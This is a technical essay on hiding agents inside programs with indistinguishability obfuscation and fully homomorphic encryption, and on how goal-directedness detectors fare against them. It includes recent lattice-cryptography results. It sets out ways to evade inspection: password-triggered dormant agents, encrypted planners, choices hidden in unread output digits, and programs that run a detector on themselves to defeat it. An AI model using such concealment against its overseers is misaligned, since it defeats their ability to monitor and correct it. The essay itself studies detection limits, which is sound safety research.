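Plain LWE with 1,024 unknowns and 1,024 equations needs a table of 1,048,576 coefficients. Ring-LWE uses a structured lattice, in which each row of the table is a shifted copy of the one before, with a change of sign where it wraps around. The first row determines the rest, so the table can be stored as 1,024 numbers. The number of entries in that row is the degree of the ring. Module-LWE divides the table into a grid of smaller blocks with this structure, and the number of blocks along each side is its rank. A table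 of rank 4 and degree 256 also covers 1,024 unknowns and needs 4,096 numbers.

The FHE schemes BGV, BFV and CKKS normally use Ring-LWE. TFHE, another common scheme, encrypts single bits with plain LWE but uses structured lattices for bootstrapping, which reduces the noise in ciphertexts. Gentry, Sahai and Waters published a scheme in 2013 that needs no structured lattice, but it has larger keys and slower computation. The lockable obfuscators described earlier also use plain LWE.

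To run an agent indefinitely, all of these FHE schemes also need circular security, meaning that the secret key stays safe when it is encrypted under its own public key. Semantic security doesn't guarantee this. Suppose Encrypt checks whether its message is the matching secret key, by using it to decrypt a few test ciphertexts, and outputs the key unencrypted if it is. The scheme remains semantically secure, because no efficient attacker can find the secret key and submit it as a message. But publishing an encryption of the secret key would reveal the key.

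This example is contrived, but nobody has proved the standard FHE schemes circularly secure from LWE. Canetti, Lin and colleagues showed in 2015 how to build FHE without assuming circular security, using subexponentially secure iO instead.

### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, with proofs that a computer can check. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal version of the company's Claude model found the results. Three papers support the security of lattice cryptography, and the fourth gives a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices.

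Anthropic had shown the results to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their review panel's statement, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), gives the running time. For module lattices of rank k over rings of degree n, where n is a power of two, the algorithm takes

n^(poly(k) · log n)

steps, ignoring polynomial factors. Here poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank, the time is n^(O(log n)), which is quasi-polynomial. The algorithm applies to certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE.

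Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Ignoring constants and taking logarithms in base 2, n^(log n) overtakes n^10 once n exceeds 1,024. Doubling n from 65,536 raises n^(log n) only from 2^256 to 2^289, but it squares the number of steps in an attack that takes 2^n steps.

The algorithm is therefore not efficient in the sense used here. As long as no polynomial-time attack exists, the theorem that no efficient detector can find an agent under FHE still holds for Ring-LWE schemes, even for quantum detectors. But any proof that needs Ring-LWE to be subexponentially hard for quantum computers fails for the versions the algorithm solves. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, applies a stricter standard of hardness than resistance to polynomial-time attacks and writes that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum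 computers.

How much the algorithm matters depends on how a scheme's designers make it more secure:

| Problem | Ring degree | Rank | Typical use | To increase security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LWE | 1 | Hundreds or more | Lockable obfuscation, slower FHE | Raise the rank |
| Module-LWE | 256 | 2 to 4 | ML-KEM, a US encryption standard | Raise the rank |
| Ring-LWE | Often 8,192 to 131,072 | 1 | Faster FHE | Raise the degree |

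The speed-up appears as the degree grows, so it does not apply to plain LWE. ML-KEM's degree is fixed at 256, and CIRG estimates that breaking even its smallest version with the new algorithm would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks need. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also explains that the algorithm helps only at extremely large degrees.

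CIRG didn't assess FHE, but the faster FHE schemes have rank 1 and are made more secure by raising the degree, which is the case where the attack scales best. It is reasonable to infer that they have lost more of their long-term safety margin than ML-KEM has, although nobody has published an estimate of the resources needed to attack them. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. If it became polynomial, an efficient quantum detector could find agents hidden by FHE schemes built on the affected problems, and a programmer would have to use plain LWE instead.

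The evidence that plain LWE is secure has become somewhat stronger. Anthropic reported no faster quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no faster attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems that use either structured or unstructured lattices. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) also concludes that unstructured lattices are unaffected. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer, but she also co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption.

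In August 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, posted a draft claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Earlier work had connected that problem to lattices, so the algorithm would have threatened plain LWE as well. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem that rules out Simon's approach, and said they knew of no repair that meaningfully gets around it. Simon revised the draft in October, but they have not withdrawn the theorem.

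### Slightly faster attacks on ordinary computers

Another new attack doesn't need a quantum computer. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with extensive prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, describes an attack on Ring-LWE when the secret consists of zeros and ones. The attack uses a theorem from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and takes time 2^(O(N/√log N)), where N is the ring degree times the number of samples times the number of low-order bits the attack keeps from each coefficient.

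For N of about one million, the square root divides the exponent by only about four or five, ignoring constants. The document does not claim a practical attack, because the constants are extremely large. Some FHE schemes use secrets of this kind, but the attack is still very far from polynomial time.

An attack of the same speed on a local pseudorandom generator would also be too slow to contradict the assumptions behind iO, though designers might need larger parameters. Such an attack is subexponential because √log N grows without limit, but for large N it takes longer than 2^(N^0.9) steps. The iO proofs use "subexponential" in a different sense. They assume only that no attack succeeds within 2^(n^ε) steps for some ε above zero, which could be far below 0.9.

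### What the undisclosed findings affect

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency and two other government offices jointly disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the US post-quantum standards.

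Neither statement names the affected systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Prince had received a briefing, but he was giving advice rather than describing the findings.

Other accounts focus on 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, which many websites use. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the methods listed in the NSA's technical guidance that such curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident because the NSA had already preferred the same alternatives in earlier guidance. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA doesn't say in the guidance that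 the listed methods have weaknesses. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) relays a report by the security writer Bruce Schneier that a source he considers reliable told him P-256 was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any attack that beats the intended security level, even an impractical one.

No public source establishes that the findings affect pairings. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) raises the question but leaves it open. The implications for iO described here are therefore inferred from the mathematics. Pairings use elliptic curves, so a polynomial-time method for computing discrete logarithms on every curve would let even ordinary computers break the known pairing-based constructions of iO. If the weakness affects only certain curves, or only shortens an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^80, designers could switch to other or larger curves and the theorems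 would still apply.

Even a subexponential attack on pairings wouldn't necessarily break iO. Ordinary computers can already compute discrete logarithms in subexponential time in the finite fields that pairings map into, and the iO proofs still hold if ε is small enough. If pairings were completely broken, lockable obfuscation and FHE based on LWE would remain.

### Could anyone hide a large agent today?

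The theorems about hidden agents allow the programmer any polynomial amount of computation, so they can be true even if the agent would take too much computation to run in practice. iO is currently impractical for almost all programs. At a 2014 conference, researchers released an obfuscated program that checked a 14-bit password and took up 25 gigabytes. Bernstein, Hülsing and colleagues recovered the password in 19 minutes with 21 computers. In 2016, a framework called 5Gen obfuscated an 80-bit password check. Both used multilinear maps, which later attacks undermined. Suegami and Bottazzi's team has released code for Diamond iO and tested it on small circuits, but nobody has published an implementation of Jain, Lin and Sahai's constructions that could obfuscate a program of useful size.

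FHE is much closer to practical use. In its designers' tests, the TFHE software evaluated one encrypted logic gate in about 13 milliseconds on a single processor core. At that speed, the hypothetical 3,000-gate planner from the seven-square game would need about 39 seconds to choose a move. Hiding which program is running takes longer, because the runner has to evaluate a larger universal circuit instead of the planner's own circuit.

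Other schemes pack thousands of numbers into each ciphertext, which suits neural networks better. *THOR* (2024), a system for running language models on encrypted text, took ten minutes on one graphics processor to run a model of about 110 million parameters on 128 tokens, or pieces of text. *Cachemir* (2026) reduced the time for an eight-billion-parameter model to less than 100 seconds per token. A modern graphics processor can produce dozens of tokens per second with an unencrypted model of that size, so encryption still makes the model several thousand times slower.

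These systems also wouldn't hide an agent. They encrypt the user's text but leave the model's parameters readable, so an inspector could examine the model like any other program. To hide the model, a programmer would have to encrypt its billions of parameters too. The encrypted parameters would take up far more storage, and many multiplications of a ciphertext by a known number would become slower multiplications of two ciphertexts. Someone with a large budget could run a small agent entirely under FHE today, but a hidden agent the size of a leading language model would be extremely slow and expensive to run.

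## Do hidden agents defeat every tractable detection method?

Researchers have proposed several ways to recognise an agent. Some examine a program's code, and obfuscation can defeat them. Others use only behaviour, which an obfuscator has to preserve, so they still work on an agent that acts openly. Each method below is tested on the same three programs. The first is an obfuscated planner choosing moves in the seven-square game. The second is an obfuscated dormant agent that returns "stay" until it receives a 128-bit password. The third is a planner running under FHE, watched by someone who lacks the secret key.

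### Searching the code

The most direct method looks for the parts of an agent, which *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* takes to be a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. A detector could find all three in the planner's readable source. The world model is a routine that computes where each move leads, the planning module is a loop over 27 sequences of moves, and the representation of values is a sum of distances from the food.

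Turning this into a general test requires defining what counts as a world model or a planning module in arbitrary code. The write-up leaves this open, as well as what makes one thing a model of another. It also mentions that agent structure may be formally undecidable.

A better definition of structure would help with readable programs but not with the obfuscated planner. Under iO, no efficient procedure can distinguish the planner from an equally large comparison rule, even if the procedure uses a perfect definition of structure.

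The same search fails on the dormant agent, which iO makes indistinguishable from a program that always stays put. Under FHE, the inspector sees a universal circuit processing ciphertexts, whose structure is the same whether it runs a planner or a clock.

### Comparing a policy with random ones

The score in *Finding Goals in the World Model* comes from the work of Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of agents, and measures how rarely a random policy does as well as the observed one. For a policy π, a utility function U and a distribution ξ over policies,

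g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[V(σ) ≥ V(π)], with σ drawn from ξ.

Here V(σ) is the average utility, according to U, of following policy σ across the possible worlds.

Any behaviour is optimal for some contrived utility function, such as one that rewards exactly that behaviour. The proposal therefore weights each utility function U by 2^−K(U), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. On a log scale, this means ranking utility functions by g(π | U) − K(U). According to the proposal, researchers will probably have to find the best balance between the two terms by experiment.

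The seven-square game has 3^7 = 2,187 possible policies. If U rewards being close to square 3, the planner's policy is the only one that does best from every starting square, so its score is log₂ 2,187, or about 11.1 bits. Describing U in an ordinary programming language takes more than that. Subtracting the description length from the score therefore gives a negative number, and the behaviour isn't good evidence of a goal. On a row of 2^20 squares, the same calculation gives a score of about 1.66 million bits, while describing the goal still takes only a few hundred.

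Obfuscating the planner does not change any of these numbers, because its policy stays the same. The method therefore flags the obfuscated planner, but it also flags the lookup table and the comparison rule.

The score is hard to calculate because nobody can estimate a probability of 2^−1,660,000 by trying random policies, and no algorithm computes K(U) for every U. The proposal's implementation handles only very small sets of policies, utility functions and environments. Realistic cases would need an efficient approximation.

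Before the detector can score a person represented inside a world model, it has to find the computation that represents them. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* addresses this with the bridge transform, which takes beliefs about physics and mathematics and determines which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, a program is running if the state of the world reveals its output. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit with probability 90% if the output is 1 and 20% if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 30% (20% for "lit" and 10% for "unlit"), so the probability that the program isn't running is at most 30%.

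By this definition, the bridge transform correctly counts the planner under FHE as running. With a genuine public key and a correct scheme, no ciphertext can encrypt both 0 and 1, so the ciphertexts for the planner's two possible output bits don't overlap. But the definition compares the two ciphertext distributions without limiting computing power. No efficient procedure can tell them apart, so an efficient approximation of the bridge transform can't find the encrypted planner unless it breaks the encryption.

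### Goals or mechanisms

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat detection as a comparison between two kinds of explanation. An agent explanation predicts behaviour from a goal. A device explanation predicts it directly from inputs, as one might predict a falling stone from the laws of motion. Let M_g be the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all the agent explanations, and let M_d be the same average over the device explanations. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

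P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The test used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move based on the type of cell in front of it and its previous move, which allows 4^24, or about 280 trillion, different rules. An agent tried to reach a particular one of the four balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When the moving object went straight to the magenta balloon, the data favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, the data still favoured an agent, by about 98,000 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the data favoured a device by hundreds of millions to 1.

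Whether an object is judged an agent or a device depends on which goals the observer considers. In one test, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the observer considered only fixed goals, the device explanation fitted better. After Orseau and colleagues added agents that occasionally change goals, the agent explanation fitted much better than the device explanation.

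The same method works in the seven-square game. Let the devices be rules that give a move for each square, and let the agents have seven possible goals, one for each square. Suppose the observer sees one move from every square. The device explanations assign each move a probability of 1/3, so M_d = (1/3)^7, or about 0.00046. For an agent with a given goal and an unknown error rate, the formula from Orseau and colleagues starts from

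1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)),

where T is the number of moves, T⁺ is the number that were best for that goal, and C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ moves from T. Each mistake multiplies this by a further 1/2, since two wrong moves were available. The goal of reaching square 3 explains all seven moves, which gives 1/8. Averaging over the seven goals gives M_g ≈ 0.0185, so the probability of an agent is about 97.6%.

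This verdict applies to the planner, obfuscated or not, and to the table and the comparison rule. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence, noting that the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo plays at a high level without searching ahead, and that its behaviour is much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its long list of weights.

A broader set of device explanations can weaken the method. If the set includes every computable device, weighted only by description length, it also includes an interpreter for agents. Any agent then has a device description that is longer by at most the length of that interpreter, so the evidence for an agent never exceeds a fixed number of bits, however long someone watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises computing time, because an interpreter that works out an agent's best move may be slow.

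Under FHE, the observer sees only ciphertexts. The best efficient explanation of them is that the machine keeps applying Evaluate to the previous ciphertexts. This mechanical explanation fits the clock and the planner equally well, so the method classifies both as devices.

### Changing the world and watching the policy

Behaviour can also look purposeful by accident. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to criticise the comparison in *Agents and Devices*, which considers only what a system actually does. It also notes that compression can't reveal a goal when a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, because a record of that choice can't be made any shorter.

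Under their alternative definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. Ice makes it slip in the opposite direction 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 90%, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the probability that the cheese is on the right is changed to 10%, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it goes left instead. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it would not respond to a wider pipe.

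To make this a procedure, Kenton and colleagues describe a system by variables, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a "mechanism", which specifies how it depends on the others. The mouse's mechanism is its policy. The experimenter holds everything else fixed, changes one mechanism, and checks whether another responds. The algorithm identifies a decision and its goal from two further experiments:

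- The policy must still respond to a change in the goal variable's mechanism after the experimenter cuts that variable off from everything it affects. This excludes variables that matter only as a means to something else.
- The policy must stop responding when the experimenter cuts the decision off from everything it affects. This excludes responses that have nothing to do with the decision's consequences.

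Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always act optimally and that the experimenter can give each variable any deterministic mechanism. The basic version also requires a lot of computation. With 30 two-valued variables, there are 870 ordered pairs to test, each with up to 2^28 settings of the other variables, for a total of up to about 230 billion comparisons. They mention faster procedures, but these usually require more assumptions.

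The original planner fails this test even when its code is readable. If someone reverses the controls, the planner still computes its moves as if "right" increased the number of its square, so it returns the same moves and goes away from the food. A thermostat also fails, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started cooling the room. Kenton and colleagues count such a system as an agent only together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if its actions had different effects.

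A planner that also takes the game's rules as input passes the test. Given a description of the reversed controls, it returns "left" where it used to return "right". An obfuscated copy must do the same, so the test detects it too. The comparison rule would also pass if a programmer made it swap left and right whenever the controls are described as reversed.

Obfuscation does prevent interventions inside the program. An inspector can change the number that stores the food's location in the readable planner and see the planner's moves change to match, but nobody can find that number in the obfuscated version.

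Kenton and colleagues require a clear way both to set and to measure every variable. Under FHE, the inspector can intervene but can't read the result. The public key lets anyone encrypt a description of the reversed controls and feed it to the planner. The planner adapts, but its new moves are as unreadable as the old ones.

Their method also takes the list of variables as given. If the list leaves out an agent's true goal, the algorithm labels the variables that lead to it as goals. If it leaves out a decision, the algorithm may label the decision's effects as decisions. The later *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* states that the algorithm works for a given set of variables and under certain assumptions.

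### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a quantity called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random:

MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log σ(d | x) − log(1/m))].

The sum is over decisions, where d is the decision taken, x is what the system observed, and m is the number of options. The average is over what happens when the system follows its policy π, and the maximum is over a set of model policies σ. For each average utility that a policy could reach, this set contains the most random policy that reaches it, so the measure also covers agents that pursue U incompetently.

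Suppose a mouse can run in two directions and runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model policy also chooses the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

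MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. The score fell as they made the policy more random. It also fell as they enlarged the goal from one square to four, since success was then weaker evidence that the policy was deliberately pursuing the goal. When they let the algorithm search for the utility function, the score stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to have a narrower goal.

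If the planner in the seven-square game makes a single move and U rewards being close to the food, its MEG is log 3, or about 1.10, the maximum for three options. Obfuscation doesn't change this, and the table and the comparison rule also score log 3. The dormant agent scores zero because without its password it always returns "stay", which brings it no closer to the food on average than random moves would, assuming moves off the end of the row have no effect.

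MacDermott and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem. The measure applies only to the situations where someone observes the system, so two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different situations. They also warn that a low score isn't evidence that a system has no goals, because it may have a goal that depends on a variable nobody measured. If the set of utility functions is broad enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs, so measuring a language model against the text it produces would reveal little.

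The encrypted planner scores low for a different reason. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any outcome that a system's decisions can't influence. Without the key, an efficient detector can't find any effect of the planner's choices outside the encryption, so the planner's score is negligible for every outcome the detector can read. The ciphertexts don't help, because the detector can't distinguish them from those of an encrypted clock.

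MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply the measure to a neural network's hidden states, which could reveal goals that the network's behaviour doesn't show. The measure would then be a code-based method, and obfuscation would defeat it for the same reason it defeats the search for agent structure.

No obvious successor to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* solves these problems. *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency* instead classifies systems by how much their processing of inputs changes over time. Systems in the lowest class have no memory and turn inputs directly into outputs, as the planner does, while those in the next class have internal states. A necessary condition can only rule out agents, and under FHE it can't do even that, because every encrypted program, including a clock, appears to keep updating a memory.

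### What behaviour can and cannot reveal

Obfuscating a program does not change its behaviour-based scores. If a score s depends only on the function a program computes, then s(O(P)) = s(P) for every program P and every obfuscator O. This needs no cryptographic assumption, because an obfuscator preserves the function by definition. An agent that acts openly can therefore use obfuscation to hide how it chooses its moves, but not how well those moves serve a goal.

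| Method | What it needs | Active, obfuscated agent | Dormant agent, trigger unknown | Agent under FHE, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for agent structure | Readable code | Fails if a non-agent of similar size behaves the same way | Fails | Fails |
| Kosoy and Appel: comparison with random policies | The policy and its effects on utility | Same score as before | Sees only the harmless behaviour | Fails if it must be efficient |
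| Orseau and colleagues: goals or mechanisms | Readable inputs and outputs | Same verdict as before | Sees only the harmless behaviour | Same verdict as for a clock |
| Kenton and colleagues: response to changes | Variables it can set and measure | Succeeds if the changes reach the program as inputs | Sees no response | Can intervene but can't measure |
| MacDermott and colleagues: MEG | Observed decisions and outcomes | Same score as before | Scores zero in the example above | No noticeable score |

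The scores apply to a whole program, which limits their use when the agent is only part of it. Suppose a world model predicts the weather and also simulates a person. An obfuscator has to preserve the forecasts, but not the boundary around the person. Without that boundary, an inspector can't give the simulated person an observation, read the response or substitute a random policy. If the person has no effect on the forecasts, the program's behaviour contains no trace of the person.

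An active agent can also express its choices in details that nobody examines. A weather program might encode its choices in the last decimal place of each temperature it forecasts. A detector that rounds the forecasts to whole degrees would miss them, and so would one that checks the decimals but doesn't know which outcome they are meant to influence. MacDermott and colleagues note that even the choice between a coarse and a detailed version of the same variable can change the score.

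Whether random testing finds a dormant agent depends on how rare the agent's trigger is. If one input in a million wakes the agent, three million random tests will find it 95% of the time. If the trigger is a 128-bit password, someone who had tried a billion passwords per second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in 700 billion of finding it.

### A program that runs its own detector

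Another argument applies to all detectors and uses no cryptography. Fred Cohen applied it to computer viruses in 1987. Given any detector D, a programmer can write a program Q that contains a copy of D. Q runs D on Q's own source code, which it can obtain by a standard programming technique. If D returns "agent", Q stays put forever. If D returns "no agent", Q runs the planner. D is wrong about Q in both cases.

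Making D random does not help much. Q can run its copy of D 1,000 times and estimate the probability that D outputs "agent" to within a few percentage points. Q then runs the planner if the estimate is below one half and stays put otherwise. D will be wrong at least half the time, apart from a small sampling error.

The argument works only for definitions of an agent that depend on what a program does. Q's source always contains the planner, even if Q never runs it. If a detector's task is to find programs that contain an agent's code, "agent" is the correct answer for Q, and there is no contradiction.

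The programmer also needs D's code in order to put a copy in Q, so this fails if the inspector keeps D secret or chooses it after the programmer has finished. If the inspector publishes D and keeps only a random key secret, Q can still run its copy with random keys of its own, and D will again be wrong at least about half the time.

Q also needs enough time to run D. Suppose D takes n² steps to examine an n-bit program, and Q is 100,000 bits long. Q then needs 10 billion steps before its first move. If the rules require a move within a billion steps, Q can't finish running D in time. A detector can avoid the trap by running longer than the programs it examines, although this doesn't make it accurate in other cases.

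The diagonal argument shows that for every detector D there is a program Q that defeats it, but Q has to be written specially for D. The cryptographic results provide a single pair of distributions that defeats all efficient detectors, so the programmer doesn't need to know anything about the detector. The detector may run much longer than the hidden agent, as long as its running time is polynomial. These results also show that detectors fail on typical samples, not just on a specially written program. However, they rely on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard, which the diagonal argument doesn't need. The diagonal argument also applies to detectors that take exponential time, provided that Q has time to run them.

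Q can make D return a wrong answer only because D must return one of two answers. If D may also return "don't know", it can do so for Q and avoid a mistake, whatever Q does next.

### Rejecting whatever is unreadable

A cautious detector approves a program only if it can establish that the program contains no agent, and rejects everything else. If its reasoning is sound, it never approves a hidden agent, no matter how strong the cryptography is.

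This is consistent with the theorems, which allow a detector to miss fewer agents if it raises more false alarms. On programs that iO or FHE conceals, the cautious detector misses no agents but has a false-alarm rate of 100%. How serious a drawback this is depends on how many harmless programs are unreadable.

Suppose an inspector receives a million programs, of which 100 contain hidden agents. Of the 999,900 harmless programs, 2% are unreadable because their owners encrypted or obfuscated them to protect private data or trade secrets. The detector rejects all 100 programs that contain agents and the 19,998 unreadable harmless ones, so only about one rejected program in 200 contains an agent. If 60% of the harmless programs were unreadable, the detector would reject 599,940 of them, and only one rejected program in 6,000 would contain an agent.

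Efficient tests of the code can't tell the agents from the harmless programs among these rejected programs if the two groups come from indistinguishable distributions. Any efficient rule that released 90% of the 19,998 harmless programs would also release about 90 of the 100 agents. Behavioural tests can help identify agents that act openly. If they identified 40 of the agents, the inspector would still have 20,058 rejected programs, 60 of which contained agents.

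Someone could easily overwhelm the inspector by encrypting a million clocks, which doesn't require running any of them. If the inspector rejected these along with the original 20,098 programs, only about one in 10,000 rejected programs would contain an agent.

The inspector can sometimes reduce false alarms. If a program has 20-bit inputs and no memory, the inspector can run it on all 1,048,576 of them and use the resulting table in its place. A lookup table isn't an agent under the definition used here, so the detector can approve the table without knowing what the original program contained. A program with 300-bit inputs has far too many inputs for this to work. A key or the original source code could also make some programs readable, but someone would have to give it to the inspector.

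Even without cryptography, a detector that never wrongly approves an agent must reject some harmless programs. If it approved exactly the programs without agent-like behaviour, it would decide a nontrivial semantic property, which Rice's theorem rules out for programs in general. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform has a similar limit. It can show that a program is running, but never that one isn't, because a more detailed view of the physical world might reveal further computations, so a cautious detector based on it alone would never approve anything.

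Readable rules don't guarantee a readable program either. The rules of Conway's Game of Life are short and simple, but a detector would also have to analyse the starting pattern. Similarly, the code that runs a learned neural world model is short and clear, but the network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers. *Finding Goals in the World Model* offers no method for listing the computations in such a network, so a cautious detector that needed this list would have to reject every neural world model, even those in which nobody had tried to hide an agent.

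## What can a detector do with more than the code?

The theorems about hidden agents assume that an inspector has only the finished program and public information. An inspector might also obtain a key, watch a programmer build the program, or control which programs may run. Some of these advantages make detection easy, and others make it unnecessary.

### Keys as witnesses

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof, called a witness, that an efficient procedure can check. Finding an agent under FHE is such a problem, provided that some efficient detector F can recognise agents in readable code. Given a public key pk and a properly made ciphertext c, the inspector wants to know whether there is a string of coin flips r such that

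KeyGen(λ; r) = (pk, sk) and F(Decrypt(sk, c)) = 1.

The witness r consists of the random bits that the programmer used to generate the keys. An inspector who has r can rerun KeyGen, confirm that it returns the right public key, decrypt the program and apply F. If F returns 0, r also proves that c contains no agent, because in a correct scheme every secret key that matches pk decrypts c to the same program. The only hard step is finding r, which the inspector could also do efficiently if P equalled NP.

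For a dormant agent that waits for a 128-bit password, the password is the witness. A detector that is given the password can check it with a few runs of the program, but one that has to search for it may need up to 2^128 attempts.

For a program compiled with iO, the witness is the original source code and the obfuscator's coin flips. The inspector reruns the obfuscator with these and checks that the output matches the program bit for bit. This proves less than a decryption key does, because the definition of iO allows a planner and a lookup table to compile to the same program. A second witness could then contain the table as its source code, and both witnesses would be valid.

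All of this depends on F. If the decrypted program is a neural world model, an inspector with the key still has to find agents in an unobfuscated network.

An owner who wants to keep a program private can still cooperate with the inspector. In the 1980s Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, anyone who has a witness for an NP statement can prove the statement without revealing the witness. The owner of an encrypted clock could use this method to prove that F returns 0 on the hidden program, and the inspector would learn nothing else about it. But the owner of an agent can refuse, and an owner who knows how F works can look for an agent that F misses.

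### Telling two mechanisms apart

Even an inspector who can read a program may be unable to tell why it produced a particular output. Paul Christiano examined this problem in 2022 in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, published by the Alignment Research Center, a group that looks for mathematical explanations of how AI systems behave. Suppose a function f can return 1 on an input for either of two clearly different reasons. Christiano asked whether every such function has an efficient discriminator, a procedure that determines which reason applies to a given input.

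Christiano's hardest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, one picks a random number a below n and computes the remainder when a^n is divided by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. For n = 7 and a = 3, 3^7 = 2,187 leaves a remainder of 3, so 7 passes. For n = 15 and a = 2, 2^15 = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 can't be prime.

Every prime passes for every a, but so do rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. A number n without repeated prime factors passes for every a if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition because its only prime factor is itself, and 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

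The Rabin–Miller test is an efficient discriminator in this case because it also checks smaller powers of a. Modulo 561, 2^280 is 1 but 2^140 is 67, so 67 is a square root of 1. Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, so 561 is composite.

Christiano knew of no example in which two clearly distinct mechanisms lacked an efficient discriminator, but he put the chance at only about 20% that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough for his purpose. He wanted to recognise when an AI predicts good sensor readings only because someone will have tampered with the sensors. He was doubtful partly because the claim covers every possible circuit, so a failure to find counterexamples is weak evidence, and partly because a discriminator may exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, mathematicians knew the Fermat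 test long before they had a reliable way to exclude Carmichael numbers, and there is no obvious automatic way to turn the Fermat test into one that excludes them.

Obfuscation makes this gap between what exists and what can be found very wide. Suppose a program uses a secret key K to assign a random-looking bit to every square on a long row. On squares with a 1 it runs the planner, and on squares with a 0 it runs the comparison rule, which always gives the same move as the planner. By the definition of iO, the compiled program is indistinguishable from an equally large one that contains only the comparison rule and doesn't depend on K. An efficient discriminator that sees only the compiled program therefore can't do noticeably better than chance at guessing which mechanism the programmer assigned to a given square. Anyone who knows K can compute the answer immediately.

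### The no-coincidence conjecture

K is a short piece of advice that makes an unreadable program understandable. A 2025 conjecture implies that similar advice exists for every program whose behavior is surprising enough.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The paper applies this principle to reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

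A random circuit is very unlikely to have this property. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and if C behaves like a random permutation, each has a chance of about 2^−n of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them does is about e^(−2^n), which is about 10^−445 for n = 10. Some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

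The conjecture states that there is an efficient verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that

- for every C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

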